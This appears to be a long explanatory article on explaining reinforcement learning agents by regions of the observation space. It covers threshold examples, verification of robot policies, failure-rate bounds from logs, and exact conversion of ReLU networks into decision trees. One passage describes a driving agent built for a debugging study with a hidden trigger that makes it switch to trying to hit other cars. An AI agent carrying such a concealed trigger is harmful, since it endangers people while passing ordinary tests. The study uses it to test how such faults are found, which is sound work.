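# Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents by Regions of the Observation Space

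## What is a region-level explanation of an agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, a list of numbers such as sensor readings, and responds with an action. The environment then returns the next observation and a reward, a number that scores the outcome. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that maps an observation to an action, so that the agent collects more reward over time. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and a person can learn very little about what the agent will do by reading the network's weights.

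A region-level explanation of such a policy divides the observation space, the set of all inputs the agent could receive, into regions and gives the action the agent takes in each one. Another way to make the policy understandable is to run the agent and examine its trajectory, the sequence of observations, actions and rewards from start to finish. *Adaptive Guidance with Reinforcement Meta-Learning* (2019) writes each step of a trajectory as a triple of these items.

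Much of the literature uses "state" where this definition uses "observation". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reserves "observation" for cases where the agent receives only partial information about the state of its environment. When the agent sees everything, the observation and the state are the same.

### A thermostat with three regions

For example, an agent might control one room and observe only the temperature T, which its sensor reports from 0 to 45 °C. Its whole policy fits in a small table, which is also a complete region-level explanation.

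| Region | Action |
|---|---|
| T below 19 °C | heat |
| T from 19 to 23 °C | do nothing |
| T above 23 °C | cool |

Suppose an engineer has no table, only the log of one cold morning. The agent heated when the sensor read 18 °C, then did nothing at 19.5 °C and 20 °C. The engineer cannot tell from this log what the agent would do at 40 °C.

The log has no reading near 40 °C. It is reasonable to guess that the agent would cool at that temperature, but the guess is based on what thermostats ought to do, not on the log. A faulty agent that behaves like the first one up to 35 °C and then starts heating again, because its training never included such temperatures, would have produced exactly the same log on that cold morning. The log does not determine the lower threshold either, since a switch at 18.2 °C fits the three readings as well as a switch at 19 °C. The table shows that the agent cools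 at 40 °C, because it cools at any temperature above 23 °C.

The table covers only sensor readings from 0 to 45 °C. It also doesn't show whether the room will ever reach 40 °C, or whether cooling would lower the temperature if it did. A trajectory does show what followed each action, but only for one run.

The example is more realistic than it looks. In *Rule Extraction and Feature Attribution*, Stieger (2025) studied agents that control heating, ventilation and air conditioning, and built decision trees to stand in for their opaque policies.

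### The vocabulary of regions

A region is a set of observations that conditions on the inputs describe, such as "T below 19". An action region is the set of *all* observations for which the policy chooses one given action. Pokou (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes*, writes it as

R_a = {s ∈ S : π(s) = a},

where S is the set of states, π the policy and a the action. Pokou has optimal policies in mind, but the definition needs only a policy that assigns exactly one action to each state. Given that, the action regions cover the whole space and never overlap. With a single input variable, the map of a threshold policy comes down to a finite list of switching points. For the thermostat these are 19 and 23.

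An action region can have several disconnected pieces. The faulty thermostat heats below 19 and again above 35, so its "heat" region has two pieces. Pokou measures this with a fragmentation index, the number of connected pieces divided by the number of actions. The sound thermostat scores 3/3 = 1 and the faulty one 4/3.

The shape of a region starts to matter when the agent has a second input, such as the outdoor temperature U, which ranges from −20 to 40 °C. A box sets an independent interval for each variable, for example T between 15 and 19 and U between −5 and 5. A polytope is more general. It is a bounded convex set defined by linear inequalities, each of which can involve both variables. If the agent heats whenever T + 0.1U is below 20, it heats until the indoor temperature reaches 21 °C when it is −10 °C outside, but only until 19 °C when it is +10 °C outside. Within the sensor ranges,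 this region is a four-sided figure with one slanted side. No single box matches it, and a collection of boxes could only approximate the slanted side in steps.

A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests that ends in a leaf. For the one-variable thermostat, the first test is whether T is below 19. If it is, the action is "heat". Otherwise, a second test checks whether T is above 23, and the action is "cool" if it is and "do nothing" if it isn't. The observations that reach a given leaf form a region. These regions are boxes if each test uses one variable, and polytopes with slanted sides if the tests use weighted sums of variables. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) uses slanted tests because they follow a curved boundary with far fewer splits. It calls the set of observations at one leaf a simple region and allows a region to be a union of several simple regions,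 as the faulty thermostat's "heat" region would need to be.

The remaining term, linear region, concerns how a neural network computes. Many policy networks use the ReLU, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Consider a thermostat that sets its power continuously, in percent, with positive numbers for heating and negative ones for cooling:

u = 4·ReLU(19 − T) − 4·ReLU(T − 23).

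Below 19 °C, only the first ReLU is active and the formula is u = 76 − 4T. Between 19 and 23 °C, both ReLUs output zero, so u = 0. Above 23 °C, the formula is u = 92 − 4T. At 40 °C this gives u = −68, which means cooling at 68 percent of full power. A linear region is a set of observations on which the network computes a single formula of this kind, a linear function plus a constant, and this network has three. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the density of these regions along an agent's trajectories as a proxy for how complicated its policy is.

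Linear regions and action regions can differ. Suppose the equipment ignores any request under 20 percent. Heating then starts only below 14 °C and cooling only above 28 °C, so the "do nothing" region runs from 14 to 28 °C. It contains one whole linear region and parts of the two others.

### What a statement about a region can claim

Similarly worded explanations can make claims of very different strength. "For every temperature T below 19, the agent heats" assigns one action to the whole region, so it is false if the agent does anything else at even one temperature in that region. This form suits agents that choose from a short list of actions.

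Agents that set a continuous quantity need a formula instead, such as "for every T below 19, the power is 76 − 4T". The claim still covers the whole region, but the action varies within it, so the reader has to understand the slope as well as the boundary. The rules in ORCAID have this form, with a condition on the left and a linear function for the action on the right. So do the explanations in *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies* (2025), where each region consists of the observations nearest to one stored reference point and has its own linear policy. In both cases the formula approximates the original policy.

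A weaker form names the most common action and allows exceptions, as in "between 15 and 20 °C, the agent mostly heats". This statement is right for 80 percent of readings if they are spread evenly over that interval. If the room is at 19.5 °C most of the time, the statement is wrong for most readings, even though the agent and the region are the same. A "mostly" claim therefore means little without information about how often each observation occurs, which the two stronger forms do not need. Methods that cluster states and label each cluster can produce explanations of this weaker form. Saulières describes one, by Bekkemoen and Langseth, that groups states using attention maps (scores for how much each input feature influenced the decision) and displays one representative state and its action for each group. Because the grouping does not depend only on the action, the agent may well act differently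 in other states of the same group.

### Why power-grid operators wanted regions

The formulation in terms of regions and functions comes from research on electricity networks. *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks* (Logemann and Veith, 2024) aims to explain "the mapping of entire observation regions to functions for the actions" rather than only individual trajectories, so that an explanation covers every input in a region. It builds on an algorithm from *Explainability of power grid attack strategies learned by Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Logemann, 2023), which converted a small policy network into a decision tree and could trace each action region back to the observations that lead to it.

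They argue first that an operator of critical infrastructure cannot take responsibility for a control system that nobody can validate, and that good test results are not enough to validate one. In voltage control, some failures must never happen, and a log of successful days cannot rule them out. The Oldenburg group trains some agents to attack a simulated grid and others to defend it. Logemann also applied the conversion to a learned attacker, to check that the network contained no strategy unknown to its developers.

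*Putting smart agents through their paces*, a University of Oldenburg article on Veith's group, describes how developers use the method. Agents sometimes learn rules in training that make no physical sense, and the group's first system did not show how it reached its results. Veith says that with the tree, the team can see which threshold on which sensor leads to a decision and judge whether the rule is reasonable or a statistical accident. No control centre runs the system yet, and Veith considers field tests on a real grid hardly feasible for now.

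What such an explanation looks like depends heavily on the policy. In their 2024 experiment, Logemann and Veith converted a very simple controller that sets the active and reactive power of a solar inverter, and got just two regions. Almost all simulated observations fell into one of them. In that region, each of the two network outputs is a constant plus a weighted sum of the voltages at ten points of the grid. An engineer can see from the weights which voltages count most, but the formula gives only the network's output, which then passes through a non-linear scaling and the inverter's limits before it becomes a setpoint.

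### Four ways to obtain regions

Someone has to compute the thermostat's table from the policy, and how they compute it determines how far a reader can rely on it.

Exact conversion rewrites the network as a tree, as Logemann and Veith do. The tree is guaranteed to give the same output as the network for every observation in the stated range, but it can still be too large to read. For the thermostat, the only thresholds in the tree would be 19 and 23. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) does the same for controllers with discrete actions. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) extends conversion to convolutional and recurrent networks and presents the trees as ground-truth explanations, though only after a further step simplifies them.

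One can also pick a region and prove a claim about it, for example that the thermostat cools at every temperature from 30 to 45 °C. The proof guarantees the claim for every observation in that region, but not for observations outside it. In *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-Wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, Tian, Zhi and colleagues (2023) identify inaccurate results and limited scalability as the persistent problems of formal verification for deep reinforcement learning agents.

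Exhaustive search starts from a single decision and works outwards. *STACHE* (2025) collects all states that connect to the starting state through neighbouring states in which the policy picks the same action. Starting from 21 °C and moving in steps of one degree, such a search would find the readings from 19 to 23 and stop. It is guaranteed to find the whole connected set, but not other, separate pieces of the same action region. In the paper's example, a simulated taxi drives south and would still do so after many changes to the passenger's location and the destination. Such a set may include states that the agent could never reach from its current one.

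Learning from samples takes the least computation and works for the widest range of policies. This method queries the policy at many observations and fits a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the outputs. For the thermostat, the fitted thresholds might be 18.8 and 23.3. The surrogate isn't guaranteed to match the policy outside the sample, and one can only measure how often, or how closely, the two agree on test data. Logemann and Veith object that a tree built from an agent's trajectories covers only what the agent has done so far. ORCAID reduces this problem by adding random noise to typical visited states and querying the policy there too, though the sample still doesn't cover the whole space.

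### Regions among other explanations of agents

Region methods are a small part of explainable reinforcement learning. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, with a cut-off in 2024, and sorted the methods by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. The largest group at the policy level is 88 works that put the policy itself into readable form, 34 of them through a surrogate. The most common surrogate is a decision tree (17 works). Only two works use if-then rules as a surrogate, and Saulières describes these in terms very close to the definition above: a rule ties a region of the state space to an action, or to a model that returns one. Another 29 works summarise a policy, most often by selecting informative stretches of its trajectories. Explanations of single actions mostly rank input features by their influence (54 works).

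In this scheme, regions can explain either a whole policy or a single decision. The full thermostat table explains the policy, and any one row explains a decision: the agent is heating now because T is below 19, and it would do the same at any other temperature below 19. Saulières classifies trees and rules as policy explanations because the readable policy is the main product and the explanation of an action follows from it. *STACHE* instead explains a single decision by computing only the region around it.

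Exact conversion fits less well into Saulières's scheme, which divides readable policies into those trained in readable form from the start and surrogates trained to imitate an opaque policy. A converted tree is neither, because it is calculated from the finished network rather than trained. Other authors classify these methods differently. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) treats partitioning the state space as a separate family among methods that explain a policy after training. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, whose rules divide the state space in a similar way, count their method among explanations by feature importance. A literature search for region-level explanations therefore has to cover all of these headings.

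## What can a region show that recorded trajectories cannot?

The thermostat log from the cold morning holds three readings, and an engineer can be certain of the agent's action at exactly those three. To put this generally, let o₁, …, oₙ be the observations in a log and a₁, …, aₙ the actions the agent took. The log then establishes

for every i from 1 to n: π(oᵢ) = aᵢ.

For a region R, the most that follows with certainty is an existence claim: R contains at least one observation at which the agent takes a certain action. A proved region supports a claim with a different quantifier,

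for every o in R: π(o) = a,

where o also ranges over observations that the agent has never received. Both formulas assume, as before, that the policy assigns exactly one action to each observation.

A thousand logged readings at which the agent cools do not prove that it cools at every temperature from 30 to 45 °C if the log lacks some temperatures in that interval, although a single reading at which it heats at 40 °C refutes the claim. A log can show whether such a claim is true if the space is small and finite. For example, if the sensor reports whole degrees, the interval has only 16 possible readings, and a log can contain all of them. But ten sensors with 16 possible readings each have about 1.1 trillion combinations.

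A verification program can prove a claim about every input in a region by searching for exceptions instead of collecting confirming examples. *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (Amir, Corsi et al., 2022) describes a program that takes the network, a condition that defines the region, and a description of the unwanted output. It then searches for an input that meets the condition and produces that output. If the program proves that no such input exists, the claim holds throughout the region. If it finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample.

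### 780 robot policies with good records

Amir and colleagues also compared the two kinds of evidence on the same agents, which is rare. They trained policies for the Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot that must reach a target without a map. The policy receives seven laser distance readings, spaced 30 degrees apart, plus the direction and distance of the target, and chooses whether to drive forward, turn left or turn right. The researchers kept 780 policies with a success rate of at least 96 percent during training. These records gave them no reason to prefer one policy to another.

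They then checked each policy on three regions. In one, an obstacle stands straight ahead, so close that a step forward means a collision, but the robot can still turn to a free direction. In the other two, the obstacle is slightly to the left or right. A safe policy has to turn at every observation in all three regions. For 752 of the 780 policies, the verifier found at least one observation where the robot drives into the obstacle. The team also checked for endless turning on the spot, and only two policies passed every check.

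The policies had similar records, but verification distinguished between them. The team also used the verifier to find the shortest obstacle distance at which each of the two policies that passed would still drive forward, and one needed twice the distance of the other. The study does not compare proofs with perfect records, because a success rate of 96 percent allows some failed episodes and a few of the policies may well have collided during training. A single bad observation also counts as a violation, however rarely the robot would encounter it, so the count of 752 does not mean that 752 robots would crash in ordinary use.

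The researchers also tried gradient attacks, which take less computation than verification and adjust an input step by step towards a bad output. These attacks found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations that the verifier had found. When an attack finds no violations, nobody can tell whether the policy is safe or the attack missed them.

### What 1,000 clean runs establish

Logs do support statistical claims. Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs. The probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability drops to 5 percent:

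(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For n = 1,000 the bound is 0.299 percent per run, or roughly 0.3 percent. Medicine has long used the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations without complications, for series of more than 30 patients. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds the question of how thorough the search for harm was. This applies to agents too, because a log contains no recorded overheating if nobody checked for it.

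A bound of 0.3 percent per run still allows about one failure a year if each run lasts a day. The bound also requires independent runs, and 1,000 consecutive days in one building are hardly independent.

This method needs many more episodes when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated human figure that has to stand without falling. The median of its five agents fell once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one fall, which is more than the agent used in training. In a comparison of 50 versions of the agent, 36 never fell in the random tests, so the tests could not rank those 36.

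To sample better, they trained a predictor on the failures of earlier, weaker versions of the agent and used it to choose starting positions likely to end in a fall. In the median case, the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure dropped from 110,000 to 33. To estimate the failure rate under the original distribution of starts, they weighted each result to correct for the biased choice. Estimating the rate to within a factor of three, at 95 percent reliability, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. So trajectory evidence can require far fewer episodes than the simple formula suggests. But the gain depends on the final agent failing in roughly the same ways as its predecessors, and a targeted search that finds no failure does not show whether the starts it skipped are safe. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey, accordingly keeps falsification,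 the search for failing runs, outside its main categories of verification methods.

### Rare inputs and changed environments

Even a correct bound on the failure rate leaves open what the agent does at a rare input. Take the faulty thermostat that heats above 35 °C, and suppose that one run in 2,000 reaches such a temperature. Let q be the share of runs that contain the rare input and f the failure rate within those runs. If failures happen nowhere else, the overall rate is

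p = q · f = 0.0005 × 1 = 0.05 percent.

The chance that 1,000 independent runs contain no such temperature is 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 61 percent. The engineer would then correctly report a failure rate below 0.3 percent, even though the agent fails every time it gets hot. The bound restricts only the product q · f, and with q this small, f can be anything up to 1.

If the same thermostat is installed in a greenhouse where one run in five passes 35 °C, the failure rate rises to 20 percent, even though the policy is unchanged. The earlier bound no longer applies because it held for the old distribution of temperatures. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) similarly notes that conclusions from tests in simulation depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent the real ones.

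The region table is as accurate in the greenhouse as in the office if the network and the sensor stay the same, because "heats above 35 °C" doesn't depend on how often such temperatures occur. But the table doesn't give a failure rate for either place, so the engineer needs temperature records or test runs to know how often the fault will do harm. A proof may also be infeasible, depending on the network architecture, the model of the system and the complexity of the set of states.

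### Selecting and querying trajectories

So far the trajectory has been a raw log, which is unfair to the better methods. Clifford F, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, rank whole runs by importance and then test whether the agent could have done better. They start from Q(s, a), the agent's own estimate of the future reward if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. A state matters if the choice of action there makes a large difference:

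ΔQ(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), with the maximum and minimum taken over all actions a.

HIGHLIGHTS, an established tool that picks out decisive moments for video summaries, also relies on Q-values. Clifford F and colleagues multiply ΔQ by a further term and average the product over the run. Of the several terms they tried, the one that worked best uses the state's estimated value to measure how close it is to the goal. From the top-ranked runs, they take the one with the best outcome. At each state in that run, they force a different action from the one the agent took, then let the policy continue.

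In LunarLander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, the five runs ranked highest by the new score had an average reward of 207 and took 319 steps. Ranking by ΔQ alone gave an average reward of 117 and runs that lasted until the 1,000-step limit. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, the difference was slight, at 68.8 steps against 70.0. Every forced deviation from the run chosen with the new score led to a worse result in both games, whereas some deviations from the run chosen with ΔQ alone led to a better one.

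The ranking results are less impressive than they look, since anyone with the logs could find high-reward runs by sorting them by reward. The forced deviations measure how much worse the agent does when it departs from its chosen action, which no log or action map shows. But they test only one departure at a time, and only from states on the chosen path. The ranked runs also came from the whole course of training, so they included many bad ones to rank low. Clifford F and colleagues concede that most runs of a fully trained agent are nearly equal in quality and that the method offers less insight there.

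*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users search recorded runs for the clips they want, whereas selection leaves the designer to decide what is worth seeing. In its driving simulation, a user picks a start condition, an end condition and a constraint on what happens in between, for example "starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4, stays behind a car throughout". The menus allow 30,000 such queries. The tool translates the query into a formula of temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". It then turns the formula into an automaton that reads a recorded run step by step until it reaches the end of a matching clip. A reversed automaton reads backwards from there to find the start. The search took about 0.2 seconds on average.

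For a user study on debugging, the team built an agent with a hidden fault. The agent drives normally until it is in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then switches to a second policy and tries to hit other cars. A user who suspects this trigger can ask for clips that start in that situation. An ordinary region map could not represent this agent, because the same observation leads to different actions before and after the switch. The map would also need to take as input whether the switch has happened.

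Sequences also expose faults that look harmless one action at a time. Some of the Turtlebot policies turn right, then left, then right again, forever. In a map of actions, "turn right" and "turn left" would be two unremarkable entries, and nothing in either would suggest that the robot never arrives. Someone who watches one run can spot the problem in seconds. (A verifier can find such loops too, if it reasons about several steps and the transitions between regions.)

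The query tool searches a library of recorded runs, so an empty result means only that the library has no matching clip. The agent might still behave that way in a future run, and all logs share this weakness.

### Inputs that cannot occur

One objection to regions is that many of the observations they add will never occur either. Temperatures of 0 °C indoors and 40 °C outdoors are each within sensor range, but no ordinary room produces that combination. The problem grows with the number of inputs. In Logemann and Veith's power-grid experiment, the ten observed voltages rise and fall almost together, so most combinations that the individual limits allow never occur.

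A proof of good behaviour is still valid if R includes observations that can never occur. If the agent cools at every observation in R, it also cools at every observation in R that can occur. The impossible observations do make the claim harder to prove, and an attempted proof may fail because of them.

The objection is stronger for violations, because a counterexample might be an input that the robot can never receive. Amir and colleagues argue that their robot can receive any sensor reading, since it has no map and obstacles can stand anywhere. They also tested policies that the verifier had flagged on a physical Turtlebot and confirmed that they were flawed. The argument about sensor readings would not work for a power grid or a heating system, where the inputs physically depend on one another, so checking counterexamples against the real system becomes essential.

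One can also exclude impossible inputs before computing anything. Logemann and Veith do this by setting limits for each variable. In MountainCar, a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, they restrict the position to between −1.2 and 0.6 and the velocity to between −0.07 and 0.07, and discard all parts of the tree outside these ranges. Because the limits apply to each variable separately, they cannot rule out impossible combinations of individually normal values. The linear programs in their method could do so with an added linear constraint, for example that neighbouring voltages differ by no more than some small amount.

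Whoever adds such a condition has to justify it. A broken sensor, or an attacker who tampers with one, can send the agent a combination that is impossible in the grid itself, and the guarantee then no longer applies. This is a reason to include some "impossible" inputs in safety work. Trajectories avoid this problem because every observation in a log has occurred at least once, if only in a simulator.

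### Actions without reasons

A complete map of actions explains why an agent acts as it does in only one sense of "why": the region and its boundary show which conditions led to an action and what would have changed it. The map does not show what the agent gains by heating. Forced deviations like those of Clifford F and colleagues come closer to answering that question.

It is easy to read too much into a region's formula. Logemann and Veith list the weights that their controller gives to each voltage when it sets reactive power, the component of alternating current that grid operators use to control voltage. The largest weight, 0.019, belongs to bus 5, the grid point where the controlled inverter sits. They conclude that the agent has learned to identify its own bus, much like a conventional controller that uses only the voltage at its own connection. But the weight for bus 2, which lies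 close to the transformer and strongly influences the other buses, is almost as large, at 0.018.

This reading is plausible but weakly supported. Bus 11 also has a weight of 0.018, and they give no reason for it. Because the voltages move almost in parallel, quite different sets of weights could have produced nearly the same behaviour. The formula describes exactly what the network computes, but the claim that the agent "knows" where its inverter is remains an interpretation. Retraining the agent several times to see whether bus 5 gets the largest weight again would be a better test of it.

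### Regions with exceptions

A single exception makes a universal claim false. For the faulty thermostat, "cools at every temperature above 23 °C" is false, and weakening it to "mostly cools" would give up the region's advantage over a log.

The better response is to cut the exceptions out. If E is the set of observations in R at which the claim fails, then

for every o in R but not in E: π(o) = a

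is again a universal claim. For the faulty thermostat, it reads "cools at every temperature above 23 and up to 35 °C". This works only if someone knows all of E, and a single counterexample isn't enough for that. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses verification tools that search the entire domain of a safety property and return all the states in which a policy violates it, so E can be available in full. If an engineer has only sampled the exceptions, others may remain in what is left of R, and the universal claim is gone.

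The repair is simple when it removes one interval from another, but removing thousands of scattered exceptions in ten dimensions would leave a true claim that nobody could take in. A rough rule with an honestly reported error rate may then serve a human reader better, as long as nobody presents it as a guarantee.

### Matching the evidence to the question

For the thermostat, the division of labour comes out as follows.

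| Question | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|
| Is there any reading above 35 °C at which it heats? | Regions |
| Which other readings would have led to the same action? | Regions |
| How often does it fail in its present building? | Trajectories |
| Does the room get cooler after it starts cooling? | Trajectories |
| What would a different action have cost? | Trajectories with forced deviations |
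| Can a violation that a proof has found occur in this building? | Both |
| Will it work in a greenhouse? | Both: regions for its responses, runs or a model of the greenhouse for the temperatures and their effects |

Explaining a real agent often requires going back and forth between recorded trajectories and regions. Amitai and colleagues noticed that their agent for Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, sometimes hops backwards for no apparent reason. With the query tool, a user can collect the clips in which it does so although the road ahead is free, and see what happens next, including whether the hop ever gets the frog killed. To learn which features of the scene the hop depends on, the user would then need the region around one of those moments, which a search like STACHE's computes from that starting point.

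## How is a neural-network policy converted into its exact regions?

For any observation, each ReLU is either on and passes its input through unchanged, or off and outputs zero. A network of ReLUs is non-linear only because different observations switch different ReLUs on. When the set of ReLUs that are on is fixed, every remaining step is a weighted sum plus a constant, and combining these steps gives another weighted sum plus a constant. The whole network therefore reduces to one linear formula in the inputs for all observations that switch on exactly the same ReLUs.

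The activation pattern lists whether each ReLU is on (1) or off (0). Converting a policy exactly requires finding every pattern that can occur, the conditions under which it occurs, and the formula that applies when it does.

### The formula for one activation pattern

Layer k of a network multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, Wₖ, and adds a vector of biases, bₖ. For an observation x, the first layer computes

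z₁ = W₁x + b₁.

Each entry of z₁ is the input of one ReLU. Let D₁ be the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for every ReLU that is on and a 0 for every ReLU that is off. Then ReLU(z₁) = D₁z₁, because multiplying by 1 leaves an entry as it is and multiplying by 0 removes it. The second layer computes

z₂ = W₂D₁W₁x + W₂D₁b₁ + b₂.

This is again a matrix times x plus a vector. That matrix and vector are the effective weights and biases of the layer, which lead straight from the observation to the layer's values. With a hat to mark them, they follow from layer to layer:

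Ŵ₁ = W₁ and b̂₁ = b₁,

Ŵₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁DₖŴₖ and b̂ₖ₊₁ = Wₖ₊₁Dₖb̂ₖ + bₖ₊₁.

At the last layer, these formulas give the network's output. At each hidden layer, they give the conditions for the pattern. ReLU j is on if entry j of Ŵₖx + b̂ₖ is positive, and off otherwise. Each condition is a linear inequality, so the observations that satisfy it lie on one side of a straight line, or of a plane if there are more than two inputs. The observations that satisfy all the conditions form a convex set. If each input has a lower and an upper limit, this set is a polytope, possibly without some of its edges because "positive" excludes zero.

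The effective weights of a deeper layer depend on which earlier ReLUs are on. A second-layer ReLU therefore has a different switching line for each on/off pattern of the first layer, and its boundary bends wherever it crosses a first-layer line.

*Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that a tree built from these formulas gives the same output as the network for any input, provided the network has a single linear or logistic output unit. The paper's example network has two inputs and three hidden ReLUs. At the observation (0.5, −0.5), the first two ReLUs receive −1.35 and −1.5, so they are off. The formula for this pattern is 1.2x₁ − 0.12x₂ + 2.84, which gives 3.5, the same as the network's output.

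### A policy with two inputs

Take an agent that moves left or right and observes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. Its network has two ReLUs and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

o = h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.25.

The agent goes right if o is positive and left otherwise. At (0.8, 0.1), for example, h₁ is 0.9 and h₂ is 0.7, so o = 0.9 − 1.4 + 0.25 = −0.25 and the agent goes left.

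The first ReLU switches on at the line x₁ + x₂ = 0 and the second at the line x₁ − x₂ = 0. These lines are the diagonals of the square of possible observations and cut it into four equal triangles. With x₁ on the horizontal axis, the triangles can be called north, east, south and west, since "left" and "right" already name actions.

| Triangle | h₁ | h₂ | Formula for o |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | on | on | −x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.25 |
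| North | on | off | x₁ + x₂ + 0.25 |
| South | off | on | −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.25 |
| West | off | off | 0.25 |

In the east, where both ReLUs are on, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ − x₂) + 0.25, which simplifies to −x₁ + 3x₂ + 0.25. At (0.8, 0.1), which is in the east, this gives −0.8 + 0.3 + 0.25 = −0.25, as before. Multiplying the output weights (1, −2) by W₁, whose rows are (1, 1) and (1, −1), gives the same effective weights, (−1, 3). In the south, where h₁ is off, 0 replaces the first output weight, and (0, −2) times W₁ gives (−2, 2).

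These four triangles are the linear regions. To find the action regions, one has to see where each formula is positive. In the west, o is always 0.25, so the agent goes right. In the north, x₁ + x₂ is positive, so o is above 0.25 and the agent also goes right. The other two triangles each contain both actions:

- in the south, the agent goes left if x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0.125;
- in the east, it goes left if x₁ − 3x₂ ≥ 0.25.

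The two boundary lines meet on the diagonal between the south and the east, at (0.0625, −0.0625). The left region therefore has four corners: (−0.875, −1), (1, −1), (1, 0.25) and (0.0625, −0.0625). Its part in the south is a triangle with a base of 1.875 and a height of 0.9375, so its area is about 0.879. Its part in the east is a triangle with a base of 1.25 and the same height, so its area is about 0.586. Together, the two triangles cover 1.465 of the square's area of 4, or 36.6 percent.

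The left region is convex even though it joins parts of two linear regions, so if the agent goes left at two observations, it also goes left everywhere between them. The right region covers the remaining 63.4 percent and is in one piece, but it isn't convex. For example, the agent goes right at (−0.9, −1) and at (1, 0.3) but left halfway between them, at (0.05, −0.35). Knowing that the agent goes right at two similar observations is therefore not enough to conclude that it goes right between them.

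The example can also explain a single decision. At (0.8, 0.1) the agent goes left. If x₁ stays at 0.8, the agent goes left for every x₂ up to about 0.183 and right above that.

### NN2EQCDT, step by step

For two ReLUs, a person can do all this by hand. For larger networks, Logemann's thesis and a 2023 paper with Veith introduced the conversion algorithm NN2EQCDT. Logemann and Veith describe its steps in their 2024 paper. It builds the tree from the top, one layer of the network at a time:

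1. The algorithm turns each ReLU of the first layer into a test, such as "x₁ + x₂ > 0". These tests form the top of the tree.
2. Before it adds a node, it checks whether any observation within the input limits can satisfy all the tests on the path to that node. If none can, it leaves out the node and everything that would have hung below it.
3. At each leaf that remains, it reads the activation pattern off the path, since a passed test means 1 and a failed test means 0. From the pattern it computes the effective weights and biases of the next layer, turns them into new tests and attaches these to that leaf as a subtree. At the last layer, the formulas for the output take the place of tests.
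4. It removes any remaining test that has the same result for every possible observation.

Each leaf needs its own subtree in the third step because the tests of a deeper layer depend on the pattern above them. The check in the second step keeps out subtrees that no observation could reach. Logemann and Veith developed this check because the method in Aytekin's *Neural Networks Are Decision Trees* (2022), on which their algorithm builds, can produce very large trees.

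For the two-input policy, the algorithm first tests x₁ + x₂ > 0 and then, on both branches, x₁ − x₂ > 0. All four combinations are possible, so the tree has three tests and four leaves, and each leaf holds one formula from the table. The leaves give the value of o. To get actions, one can treat "o > 0" as one more test below each formula, which makes seven tests and eight leaves, or 15 nodes. Two of these leaves are impossible. In the north, for instance, going left would require

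x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ + 0.25 ≤ 0,

which no observation satisfies. In the west it would require 0.25 ≤ 0. Without these two leaves, the tests above them have only one possible result, so they go too. The tree then has 11 nodes: five tests and six leaves, two of them for "left" and four for "right".

The original version of NN2EQCDT checked each path with an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The 2024 version uses linear programming, which finds the best value of a linear objective under linear inequalities. The objective is set to the constant 0 because the check only needs to determine whether the inequalities have a common solution. Logemann and Veith chose linear programming because it takes less computation than a general SMT solver, which can also handle conditions that never arise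 in this problem.

The checks save more when more paths are impossible. According to *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (2024), the full tree for a network with one hidden layer of d ReLUs has 2ᵈ⁺¹ − 1 nodes if the leaves hold formulas. That is 7 nodes for the two-input policy and about 2.1 billion for a network with 30 ReLUs, including more than a billion leaves. But if the agent has only two inputs, 30 straight lines divide the plane into at most 466 pieces, so at most 466 of those leaves can receive an observation.

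Logemann reports that NN2EQCDT can "drastically compress a small policy model", and that considering invariants (conditions that always hold) can shrink the tree further. In the later solar inverter experiment, the whole policy had two regions. Both results are for small or very simple policies, so they don't show how large the tree would be for a policy with dozens of inputs and hundreds of ReLUs.

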